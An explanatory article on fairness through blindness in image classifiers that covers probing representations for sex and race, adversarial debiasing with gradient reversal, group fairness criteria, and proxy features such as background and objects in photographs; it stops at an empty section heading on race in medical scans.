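# Fairness through blindness in image classifiers: why removing sensitive-attribute information can fail

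## What does it mean for an image classifier to be blind to a sensitive attribute?

Fairness through blindness is an approach to preventing discrimination by machine-learning systems. It assumes that a system cannot treat people differently by sex, race or age if it has no information about these characteristics, called sensitive or protected attributes. The approach is common for image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, such as "pneumonia" to a chest X-ray or "cooking" to a photograph. To make a classifier blind, developers usually train a neural network so that its internal description of a picture contains as little information about the sensitive attribute as possible.

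Researchers in this area worry that classifiers make different errors for different people. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, recount an earlier finding that software for reading chest X-rays wrongly labelled Black and female patients healthy more often than White and male patients, although its only input was the X-ray. Dehdashtian, He and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision*, give the everyday example of a network trained to tell cooking from other activities, which will probably detect cooking at different rates in pictures of women and of men.

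### The parts of an image classifier

To a computer, an image is a grid of brightness values. A neural network passes this grid through many layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which all the layers except the last form the encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called the representation. The last layer, the task head, multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction, such as the probability that a patient has fluid around the lungs. In DenseNet-121, the network that Glocker and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the representation has 1,024 numbers and is shared by 14 outputs, one for each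 label. No single number stands for "enlarged heart" or "female", so nobody can tell what information the representation contains just by reading it.

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement in symbols. The encoder g turns an image X into a representation Z = g(X), and the task head h turns Z into a risk score R = h(Z). Comparing the score with a threshold gives the yes-or-no prediction Ŷ, and Y is the true label. The sensitive attribute A is not an input to any of these steps.

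In standard training, the developer runs labelled images through the network, measures how far its predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. This average doesn't distinguish between errors on different groups of patients. In the sample that Glocker and colleagues drew from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays, 78% of the scans came from White patients and 7% from Black patients, so a mistake that mainly affects Black patients changes the average very little.

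Many developers no longer train the encoder themselves. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took three ready-made encoders, left their weights unchanged, and trained only small task heads on top, an approach that is becoming the default in medical imaging. If such an encoder's output contains information about sex or race, every head built on it receives that information.

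### Information that nobody asked for

Researchers usually test what a representation contains by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation while the encoder stays fixed. They often score the probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For two groups, this is the chance that the probe gives a random member of one group a higher score than a random member of the other. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1.

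Glocker and colleagues trained a network to detect disease in the CheXpert scans without giving it patients' race or sex, then probed it for both attributes. For race, the AUROC was 0.78 for White patients, 0.80 for Asian patients and 0.78 for Black patients, each group against the others. For sex, it was above 0.90. An encoder trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, did about as well on race (0.77, 0.79 and 0.78). Even an untrained encoder with random weights gave 0.70, 0.75 and 0.67. The information is evidently in the pixels, and almost any encoder preserves some of it.

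Newer encoders also retain sensitive-attribute information, to differing degrees. With RAD-DINO, an encoder made for radiology, Askari and Golnari obtained an AUROC of 1.00 for sex, 0.90 for age and 0.78 for race. RAD-DINO's training data included CheXpert, which may have inflated these figures, but DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, came close with 0.98, 0.85 and 0.76. BiomedCLIP, a biomedical encoder, had the lowest values, at 0.89, 0.78 and 0.68. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026), a classifier also predicted sex from the representations of four encoders, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for women and for men) between 0.68 and 0.95.

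Whole networks trained to predict race can do much better. Those trained by Gichoya and colleagues predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data, though most radiologists believe this task is nearly impossible. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, however, found that age and sex could be predicted accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, but race much less accurately. The predictions of race seemed to depend on other known differences between the patient groups.

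Parikh and colleagues say that a representation encodes an attribute if the attribute can be predicted from it above chance on a given set of data. They note that the word "encodes" can mislead, because it does not imply that the task head uses the information. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. One head may sort objects by colour using two features, and a new head with different weights may sort the same objects perfectly by shape using the same two features. The representation then contains full information about shape, but the first head does not use it to decide colour. A high probe score is therefore a reason to look for discrimination, but is not by itself evidence of it.

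### Deleting a column and removing information

Blindness seems easy to achieve in tabular data, where a developer can delete the column for a sensitive attribute before training. For example, COMPAS, a data set on criminal defendants that fairness researchers often use, has a column for race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) gives this approach its standard name, fairness through unawareness, and its standard definition: an algorithm is fair as long as it makes no explicit use of a protected attribute.

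The best-known reply to that definition predates it. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) used the phrase "fairness through blindness" for the practice of ignoring attributes such as sex or race, and described how it fails. Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a gay man's Facebook profile almost surely does not hide his orientation, because his male friends' preferences predict it well. They called this redundant encoding, meaning that the same group information sits in several places and so survives the removal of any one of them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, dismissed unawareness as ineffective for the same reason.

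Dwork and colleagues had a further objection, which would apply even if no information about the sensitive attribute leaked. Suppose that the most talented students in one community go into engineering and the less talented into finance, while the reverse is true in the rest of the population. An employer who ignores this and recruits from finance will pick the wrong people from the first community. Ignoring community membership causes this mistake, which can happen even if the employer hires from both groups at equal rates.

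Their own proposal was more than permission to use the attribute. The "awareness" of the title refers to a distance d(x, y) that states how similar any two people are for the task in hand. A classifier M is fair in this sense if it treats similar people similarly:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how much the two people's chances of each outcome differ. Dwork and colleagues conceded that justifying such a distance was one of the most challenging parts of their framework. Most later work on images has used other approaches.

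An image has no sensitive-attribute column that can be deleted, as a table might. Dehdashtian and colleagues name this as a main difference between tabular data and computer vision, because the attribute is implicit in an image's pixels and mixed with everything else the picture shows. Almost every image classifier already counts as fair under the definition of unawareness, since it receives only pixels. Even the X-ray software that overlooked illness in Black and female patients would meet that definition. Blindness is therefore a meaningful requirement for image classifiers only if it applies to the representation.

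Researchers took up that version of the idea in the 2010s. Hardt and colleagues credit Zemel and colleagues (2013) with the aim of learning a representation that is independent of the protected attribute but keeps as much other information as possible. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) used a second network, the adversary, to pursue this aim, and noted that learning to remove information from images seemed to be a new problem in machine learning. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) defined a fair classification as one that does not condition on the attribute, and called this "fairness by blindness". *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (2019) used the name "fairness through blindness" for image classifiers trained to predict the label well while an adversary predicts the attribute badly. By the time *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*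 (2022) appeared, the approach was common in computer vision and included cruder methods, such as covering the face or the whole person in a photograph.

*Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) illustrates the intuition behind blindness with job applications: if a representation of a CV can be used to predict whether to hire the applicant but not the applicant's gender, then the decision should not depend on gender. This approach also addresses redundant encoding, where deleting a column fails because other columns hold the same information, by removing that information wherever it occurs.

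Parikh and colleagues give a short proof that supports the intuition. If the representation has the same distribution in every group, then the task head's score and yes-or-no prediction must too, because the task head computes its score only from the representation. This holds for any task head, including one that somebody trains later with bad intentions. The proof is valid, but it does not show whether training can achieve such a representation in practice, or whether fairness requires equal distributions of predictions.

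A blind classifier is blind only when it makes predictions. Its developers need attribute labels during training because the adversary learns from them. Dehdashtian and colleagues point out that image collections often lack these labels. Where labels exist, they commonly record how an annotator perceived the person in the picture.

### Three criteria of fairness

Whether blindness makes a classifier fair depends on what "fair" means. Researchers have defined the word exactly in several ways, and the three definitions most relevant here each compare statistics between two groups, group 1 and group 2.

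Demographic parity requires that both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

The vertical bar means "given that", so the left side is the probability of a positive prediction for a member of group 1. The difference between the two sides is the demographic parity gap. A perfectly blind representation guarantees demographic parity, but this criterion ignores whether the predictions are correct. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match.

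Equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues proposed instead, compares only people with the same true label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0

The formula equates the true-positive rates (the shares of ill people whom the classifier flags) when y = 1, and the false-positive rates (the shares of healthy people whom the classifier flags) when y = 0.

Calibration by group concerns the risk score R and requires that a score mean the same thing for everyone:

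P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

Among the members of each group who receive a score of 40%, about 40% should turn out to be ill. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) explains that without this, a given score could mean a higher risk in one group than in the other, which would give a doctor or judge who saw the score a clear incentive to treat the two groups differently.

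The same system can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Kleinberg and colleagues cite the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants. Critics showed that Black defendants were more often wrongly rated as high-risk and White defendants more often wrongly rated as low-risk. Other analysts replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

An invented clinic with two groups of 1,000 patients illustrates the differences. The illness is three times as common in group 1, so the groups differ in prevalence, the share of people whose true label is positive.

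| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 300 | 100 |
| Healthy | 700 | 900 |
| Flagged by a perfect classifier | 300 | 100 |
| Share flagged | 30% | 10% |

A perfect classifier flags every ill patient and no healthy one, so its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0% in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If it gives ill patients a score of 1 and healthy patients a score of 0, it also satisfies calibration by group. Yet it violates demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that calibration and a version of equalized odds for scores can both hold only when prediction is perfect or the groups have the same prevalence. Any real classifier in this clinic will therefore violate at least one of those two criteria.

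Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Suppose a system gives everyone in group 1 a score of 0.3 and everyone in group 2 a score of 0.1. If those scores match the share of positives in each group, the system is perfectly calibrated in both, even though its scores depend only on group membership.

In the clinic, a patient's diagnosis also gives information about their group. Of the 400 patients whom the perfect classifier flags, 300 belong to group 1, so anyone who learns that a patient is ill can guess group 1 and be right 75% of the time. A probe that received only the correct diagnosis would predict group membership with an AUROC of 0.60. A representation that allows a perfect diagnosis in this clinic therefore cannot be completely blind.

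## How does adversarial training remove the attribute?

Adversarial debiasing trains a second network, the adversary, to predict the sensitive attribute from the encoder's representation. At the same time, it trains the encoder to make those predictions worse, which makes the classifier blind to the attribute.

### The objective and one training step

The adversary d receives the representation Z = g(X), as the task head h does, but predicts the attribute A instead of the label Y. A loss measures how bad each network's predictions are. Most developers use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a network gave to the correct answer. If the adversary gives a 90% probability to a patient's true sex, its loss on that patient is 0.11. At 50% the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30.

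One objective combines the two losses:

min over g and h, max over d: L_task(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_adv(d(Z), A)

Training adjusts the encoder and task head to minimize this expression, which requires accurate predictions and a high adversary loss. It also adjusts the adversary to maximize the expression, which requires a low adversary loss. This is called a minimax problem. The developer chooses the weight λ (lambda), which sets how much removal counts relative to accuracy. Setting λ to 0 gives standard training. Without the task loss, the encoder could defeat any adversary by turning every image into the same list of numbers, which *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* calls the trivial solution.

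A single training step runs as follows in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), with the sensitive attribute in place of the variable that they removed:

1. The encoder turns a batch of images into representations. Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128.
2. The task head predicts each image's label, and the adversary predicts each person's attribute.
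3. The software compares the predictions with the true labels and attributes and computes the two losses.
4. It then computes gradients. The gradient of a loss on a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases.
5. The task head's weights move in the direction that lowers the task loss, and the adversary's weights in the direction that lowers the adversary's loss.
6. The encoder's weights move in the direction that lowers L_task − λ · L_adv.

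Training repeats these steps many thousands of times. The developer then discards the adversary and keeps the encoder and task head.

### Gradient reversal in numbers

The sixth step is where removal happens. For a weight w in the encoder, the update is

w ← w − μ · (∂L_task/∂w − λ · ∂L_adv/∂w)

where μ is a small step size and the two fractions are the gradients. A negative result inside the brackets makes the weight grow, and a positive one makes it shrink.

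Suppose w controls how strongly the representation responds to a feature that helps diagnose a disease but also differs between women and men. The task loss has a gradient of −0.6 with respect to w, so increasing w would improve the diagnosis. The adversary's loss has a gradient of −0.5, so increasing w would also make sex easier to predict. The encoder's combined gradient is −0.6 − λ · (−0.5), or −0.6 + 0.5λ. At λ = 1 this is −0.1, so w increases slowly and the encoder still learns the feature. At λ = 2 it is +0.4, so w decreases and the encoder unlearns the feature. The two effects cancel at λ = 1.2.

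The table compares this feature with one that predicts only the disease and one that predicts only sex.

| What the feature predicts | Task gradient | Adversary's gradient | Encoder follows, λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and sex | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
| Disease only | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Sex only | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Any positive λ removes the feature that predicts only sex and leaves the one that predicts only disease unchanged. The choice of λ matters for features that predict both, which the method treats the same way whether they are shortcuts or real signs of illness. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026), a fairness audit that applied the method, notes that the adversarial term treats all information about the attribute as undesirable by construction.

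These gradients change from step to step. Once the encoder has weakened one feature that reveals the attribute, the adversary can lower its loss by relying on another, and the gradients then push the encoder to weaken that one too. In principle, this is how the method deals with redundant encoding, and why the adversary has to keep learning throughout training.

Ordinary training software lowers every loss it receives. If a developer attached an adversary directly to the encoder, the software would add the gradients, −0.6 − 0.5 = −1.1, and the encoder would learn the revealing feature faster. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ before it reaches the encoder. The adversary still learns normally,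 and the same software can train all three networks at once.

An adversary that has barely begun to learn produces mostly noise, so developers often raise λ gradually. Ganin and colleagues used

λ = 2 / (1 + exp(−10p)) − 1

where p is the completed share of training. This gives 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. The schedule applied only to the encoder, while the adversary learned at full speed from the beginning. *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* kept λ at zero for the first five passes through the data.

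Other developers alternate the updates, training the adversary in one step and the encoder in the next. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* used this method and reports that the two networks are hard to keep in balance. The encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is very good and uninformative ones if it is very bad. Skipping the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above about 90%, and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below about 60%, sometimes improved the results. In *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that alternating gives more control over this balance, but they chose gradient reversal because earlier work had found it easier to optimise.

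### Aiming for an undecided adversary

Gradient reversal can fail to remove the attribute when the adversary lags behind the encoder. It trains the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, which is highest when the adversary's predictions are confidently wrong. But if the adversary labels every woman as a man and every man as a woman, its predictions still separate the two groups perfectly, and swapping the labels recovers the attribute.

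Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, used a target that avoids this. Their uniform confusion loss is lowest when the adversary gives every group the same probability:

L_conf = −(1/K) · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_K)

Here K is the number of groups and p₁ to p_K are the adversary's probabilities for them. With two groups, probabilities of 50% and 50% give the minimum, 0.69. Probabilities of 90% and 10% give 1.20, whichever group is correct, so the encoder's loss is no lower when the adversary is confidently wrong than when it is confidently right.

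Alvi and colleagues trained the encoder and task head to minimise L_task + α · L_conf, where α plays the role of λ and was set to 0.1. Because the confusion loss and the adversary's own loss conflict, they trained the adversary until it stopped improving, took one step on the encoder and task head, and then repeated the cycle. Their main example was an age classifier for a collection of photographs of film actors in which the women tend to be younger than the men. They called the network that had unlearned gender "blind".

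Their method can remove several attributes at once by averaging one confusion loss for each. Each attribute can have its own image collection, so the images with attribute labels don't need task labels. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021), a study of skin-lesion images, combined the confusion loss with gradient reversal.

### Projecting the gradient

Gradient reversal can also leave the encoder helping the adversary. In the numerical example, λ = 1 left a gradient of −0.1, so the revealing feature continued to grow. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, added a term that rules this out. Their update follows

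∇L_task − proj(∇L_task) − α · ∇L_adv

The symbol ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to all the weights, and proj(∇L_task) is the part of the task gradient along the adversary's gradient. Subtracting this part keeps the task update from lowering the adversary's loss, and the last term raises that loss.

Suppose the encoder has one weight on a revealing feature and one on a harmless feature, with task gradients of (−0.6, −0.3) and adversary's gradients of (−0.5, 0). Plain reversal at λ = 1 gives (−0.1, −0.3), so both weights grow. The projection of the task gradient onto the adversary's is (−0.6, 0), so the new rule at α = 1 gives (0, −0.3) + (0.5, 0) = (0.5, −0.3). The first weight now shrinks, while the second grows as fast as it would without the adversary. The drawback is that the encoder unlearns the revealing feature at any positive α, however useful that feature is for the task.

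Zhang and colleagues also differed from most other work by showing the adversary only the final prediction and letting the predictor use the attribute as an input. In a toy example, a standard model gave the attribute and a measurement correlated with it a weight of 0.7 each. After adversarial training, the weights were −0.6 for the attribute and 0.6 for the measurement. The model still used the attribute, but now to subtract the group difference from the measurement. An image encoder does not receive the attribute as an input, so it would have to estimate the attribute from the pixels to make the same correction.

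### An adversary for each true label

The adversaries described so far aim at marginal invariance, meaning that the representation has the same distribution in every group:

p(z | a) = p(z)

In the clinic from the previous section, a correct diagnosis helps the adversary guess a patient's group, so training towards this target pushes the encoder away from correct diagnoses.

Class-conditional invariance requires equal distributions only among people with the same true label:

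p(z | y, a) = p(z | y)

A developer can aim for it by giving the adversary the true label as an extra input:

min over g and h, max over d: L_task(h(Z), Y) − λ · L_adv(d(Z, Y), A)

This adversary is given the diagnosis, so it can already predict that an ill patient probably belongs to group 1. A representation that contained only the diagnosis would not improve that prediction, so the encoder could keep the diagnosis without penalty. The encoder has to remove only the information that distinguishes the groups among patients with the same diagnosis. This weaker requirement corresponds to equalized odds, while marginal invariance corresponds to demographic parity.

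Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, obtained a one-sided version without changing the network, by training the adversary only on people with one true label. Their example is a filter for dangerous online content that should not depend on topic. If the adversary is trained only on harmless posts, the encoder must remove information about the topic of harmless posts, but it can still represent the slurs that make posts on a particular topic dangerous.

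Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, gave the adversary the true label and replaced cross-entropy with a different score. With two groups and two labels, there are four kinds of people. The score adds up the share of each kind that the adversary assigns to the correct group, then subtracts 2 so that guessing scores 0. Each kind counts equally, however few people it includes. Cross-entropy averages over everyone, and Madras and colleagues constructed an unbalanced data set on which it misleads the adversary.

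### What would success guarantee?

Information theory gives a precise account of what the adversary measures. The entropy H(A) is the uncertainty about a person's attribute before anyone sees the representation, and H(A | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between representation and attribute:

I(Z; A) = H(A) − H(A | Z)

The mutual information between the representation Z and the attribute A is zero exactly when the two are independent. It equals H(A) − H(A | Z), and Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) show in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that H(A | Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy any adversary can reach. The encoder cannot change H(A), which depends only on the sizes of the groups, so raising an optimal adversary's loss lowers the mutual information by the same amount. With two groups of equal size, H(A)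 is 0.69, the loss from guessing 50% every time. If even the optimal adversary can do no better, the representation contains no information about the attribute.

Xie and colleagues worked out what the full objective becomes when the adversary and the task head are both optimal. The encoder then minimises

H(Y | Z) − λ · H(A | Z)

which means as little uncertainty as possible about the label and as much as possible about the attribute. If the attribute has nothing to do with the label, one representation can achieve both, and the value of λ makes no difference. Xie and colleagues give the example of recognising a face regardless of the lighting. If attribute and label are related, the two aims compete, and λ determines the compromise. In the clinic, learning the correct diagnosis lowers the uncertainty about a patient's group from 0.693 to 0.661. A representation that allows perfect diagnosis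 must therefore contain at least 0.032 of mutual information, and an encoder can go lower only by making the diagnosis less certain.

Madras and colleagues proved that the demographic parity gap of any classifier built on the representation is at most the optimal adversary's score. Suppose one such classifier flags 30% of group 1 and 10% of group 2. An adversary could copy it, guessing group 1 for everyone flagged and group 2 for everyone else. It would be right about 30% of group 1 and 90% of group 2. For demographic parity, the adversary's score is the sum of these two shares minus 1, which gives 0.2, the gap between the groups' rates. The optimal adversary scores at least as high as this copy, so the gap can't exceed the optimal adversary's score. Madras and colleagues also proved a matching result for equalized odds with an adversary that knows the true label.

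Madras and colleagues tested this protection on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age as the attribute. They trained an encoder, froze it, and then trained new classifiers for ten medical conditions with no fairness measure. Compared with four other methods, their encoder gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten conditions. An adversary given only the predictions and true labels did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty.

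### What the guarantee assumes

All of these results depend on an optimal adversary, and a real one may be far from optimal. Its loss is then higher than H(A | Z), and the leak looks smaller than it is. Suppose H(A) is 0.69 and the best possible adversary reaches a loss of 0.30. If the actual adversary reaches only 0.68, the apparent leak is 0.01 and the true leak is 0.39. Moyer and colleagues point out that adversarial training therefore provides no upper bound on the mutual information. Ganin and colleagues require the adversary to be able to compute every function the task head can, since otherwise the task head could use information that the adversary cannot detect.

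One classifier can recover an attribute that another misses. Xie and colleagues used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict gender from their representations of census records, and it did little better than always guessing the larger group. When Moyer and colleagues evaluated the same method on those records, their adversary predicted gender with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for always guessing the larger group.

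A second assumption is that training converges, meaning that the networks eventually stop changing much. Zhang and colleagues proved that their method reaches the chosen fairness criterion if training converges, but they acknowledge that the proof requires loss functions with a simple curved shape that neural networks rarely have. In their own experiment, which predicted income from census data, the first attempts got stuck closer to demographic parity than to the intended equalized odds. They had to increase α steadily during training while shrinking the step size, and they call the method "hard to get right and often touchy". The final model nearly met the criterion, but accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The share of high earners it missed fell from 44.9% to 44.6% for women and rose from 36.7% to 43.5% for men, so the gap narrowed almost entirely because results for men got worse.

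The proofs also concern whole populations, but in practice an adversary learns from a sample. Beutel and colleagues found that using 500 people with known gender, 1.5% of their training data, was enough to significantly affect fairness measures. This is encouraging where attribute labels are expensive, though a significant effect does not mean that the attribute was completely removed. An adversary trained on equal numbers of women and men gave more stable results and larger gains in fairness than one trained on the original mix, but it also reduced accuracy more. Imbalance is a serious problem in medical collections. In the CheXpert sample that Glocker and colleagues used, an adversary could reach 78% accuracy by always predicting "White".

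Finally, the attribute labels the adversary learns from can be wrong. Alvi and colleagues started with 150,000 pictures of actors, labeled with the gender and birth date from each actor's online profile, but many pictures showed a co-star instead of the named actor. They discarded every picture for which commercial face-analysis software disagreed with the profile about gender, or by more than ten years about age, which left 60,000. A gender classifier was 75% accurate when trained on the original pictures and 99% accurate when trained on the cleaned set. An adversary trained on the original labels would have had the same problem, and its high loss could have been mistaken for successful removal.

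### From domain adaptation to a standard component

Adversarial training against a predictor dates to 1991, when Jürgen Schmidhuber used it to make the parts of a representation unpredictable from one another. Ganin and colleagues developed the modern form for domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier trained on one collection of images work on another. Their adversary predicted which collection an image came from. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Harrison Edwards and Amos Storkey had the adversary predict a sensitive attribute instead. They tested fairness on census and hospital records, and used images only in a separate experiment that removed text from photographs of faces. Beutel and colleagues then studied which data the adversary should be trained on, and Madras and colleagues matched the adversary's objective to particular fairness criteria. Alvi and colleagues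 applied adversarial removal to gender, age and ancestry in face images.

The core of the method has changed little since then, and several recent systems use it as one component. *Stride-Net* (2026), a chest X-ray classifier, adds gradient reversal to three other training losses. *FairEnc* (2026), which detects the eye disease glaucoma, trains adversaries for several attributes at once on top of a shared network. Outside imaging, *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025) uses gradient reversal to keep a model that prioritises flood aid in Bangladesh from favouring particular districts.

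Adversarial training is also a standard baseline. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) used it this way, with the adversary's learning rate set to five times the encoder's. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) applied it to classifiers that first describe an image in human-readable concepts, and reported a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy than deleting concepts gave.

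*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech software, describes gradient reversal as the foundational adversarial strategy in that field, but warns that training can be unstable and that probes can often still recover the attribute. In September 2026, Parikh and colleagues compared several methods on chest X-rays, including an adversarial one. Every method made the attribute harder to predict, but none removed it completely. They suspect that incomplete removal explains some of the adversarial method's reported successes, because partly reducing attribute information can improve both accuracy and fairness, while removing it completely would harm them.

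## How do other features in an image stand in for the attribute?

A feature can reveal a sensitive attribute without being that attribute. *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* gives the example of a bank that must assess a loan application without regard to gender. If the employment history lists "nurse", the applicant is probably a woman, so the job is a proxy for gender. But the bank also needs the employment history to judge whether the applicant can repay the loan. Deleting the job would hide some information about gender but make the decision worse.

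The encoding is redundant because a real application contains many proxies. If the bank deleted the job, it could still infer gender from something else. Dwork and colleagues describe redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods where most residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known case of discrimination through redundant encoding. They add that such encodings can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows they exist.

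Weak proxies can also predict the attribute well when combined. Suppose that 25 features each indicate the correct gender 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority vote among them is right 85% of the time, and deleting two of them lowers this only to 84%. Real features carry some of the same information, so combining them improves accuracy more slowly, but an image contains far more than 25.

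### Shortcuts and features the task needs

Some proxies are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but have no valid connection with it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several from medicine, including the marks that surgeons draw on skin and the drains visible in some chest X-rays. Drains are used to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier that relies on them to detect the condition will miss untreated patients. Removing a shortcut takes away no valid information, but it may still lower accuracy on a test set that contains the same shortcut, which can make a good correction look harmful.

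Other proxies carry information that the task requires, as the job does for the loan, so no method can remove them without making predictions worse. Whether a proxy is required depends on the task. A handbag is a shortcut for a classifier that should recognise cooking, but a classifier that lists the objects in a photograph has to include the handbag, even though handbags appear more often with women.

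### How much do the labels themselves reveal?

*Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) estimates how much information about gender comes with the task and how much a classifier adds. The study used two collections of photographs of people, COCO, labeled by object, and imSitu, labeled by activity. In COCO, pictures with plates contain significantly more women than men, so even the correct label "plate" gives a hint about gender.

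They trained a small network, the attacker, to guess the gender of the person in a picture from the picture's correct labels alone. Dataset leakage is the share of pictures for which the guess is right:

dataset leakage = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(Yᵢ) = Aᵢ]

Here N is the number of pictures, f is the attacker, Yᵢ is the list of correct labels for picture i, and Aᵢ is the gender. The term in square brackets is 1 if the attacker predicts the gender correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Model leakage is the same quantity for a second attacker, which receives the classifier's predictions Ŷᵢ instead of the correct labels. The data for both attackers contained equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing scores 50%.

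Comparing model leakage directly with dataset leakage would be unfair, because a classifier makes mistakes, and random mistakes make the sensitive attribute harder to infer. Wang and colleagues therefore flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the classifier's predictions, then measured dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is the amount by which model leakage exceeds this adjusted figure.

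They then balanced the data by discarding pictures until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

| | COCO, original | COCO, balanced | imSitu, original | imSitu, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 22,826 | 6,156 | 24,301 | 14,684 |
| Dataset leakage | 67.7% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 54.0% |
| Adjusted dataset leakage | 60.5% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 53.2% |
| Model leakage | 70.5% | 63.2% | 76.9% | 74.8% |
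| Bias amplification (points) | 9.9 | 10.4 | 20.5 | 21.6 |

After balancing, the labels revealed almost nothing about gender, but the classifiers' predictions still revealed a good deal, and bias amplification did not fall. Wang and colleagues attribute this to unlabelled features. Suppose a collection shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and children often appear in the cooking pictures. A classifier may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women across the whole collection, it will then predict cooking too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so everything else cannot be balanced.

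These measures roughly separate the two kinds of proxy. Even a perfect object classifier would leak gender, because an attacker could infer it from the correct labels for 67.7% of the original COCO pictures. Bias amplification is the part of the leakage that a classifier of the same accuracy could in principle avoid. Both figures are estimates, since a better attacker might find more leakage, but changing the attacker's size and the amount of its training data moved the COCO result by only about two points.

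### Cues that remain when the person is hidden

To find out which features reveal gender, *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* deleted parts of the COCO photographs and trained a new network to predict gender from what remained. The gender labels came from the photographs' captions.

| What the network received | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 0.93 |
| The person on a black background | 0.93 |
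| The background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 0.80 |
| A list of the objects present | 0.75 |
| The person's silhouette | 0.75 |
| The background, with a black rectangle over the person | 0.71 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 0.65 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 0.58 |
| A white rectangle with the person's size and position | 0.58 |
| The photograph's average red, green and blue | 0.58 |

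The last result is the most surprising, because three numbers don't describe what a picture shows. The likely reason is that many of the men stood on grassy sports fields, while many of the women appeared in close-up and had lighter skin. Women also filled more of the frame, averaging 18% of the image area against 13% for men, and more often stood still. The objects most predictive of women included hair driers, handbags and teddy bears, and those most predictive of men included skateboards, ties and snowboards.

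Cues to the attribute were spread across many objects. A classifier given only 10 of COCO's 80 objects, chosen at random, still reached an AUROC of 0.58, and with 30 random objects it reached 0.67. The cues also worked outside COCO. A network trained on COCO with a rectangle over each person scored 0.61 on OpenImages, another large collection, with the people covered in the same way.

An AUROC of 0.58 is weak evidence about any one person, and *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* does not claim that these cues are harmful or that every classifier will pick them up. Some cues are also necessary for the task. An object classifier, for example, has to recognize skateboards even though men ride them more often.

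### Race in medical scans

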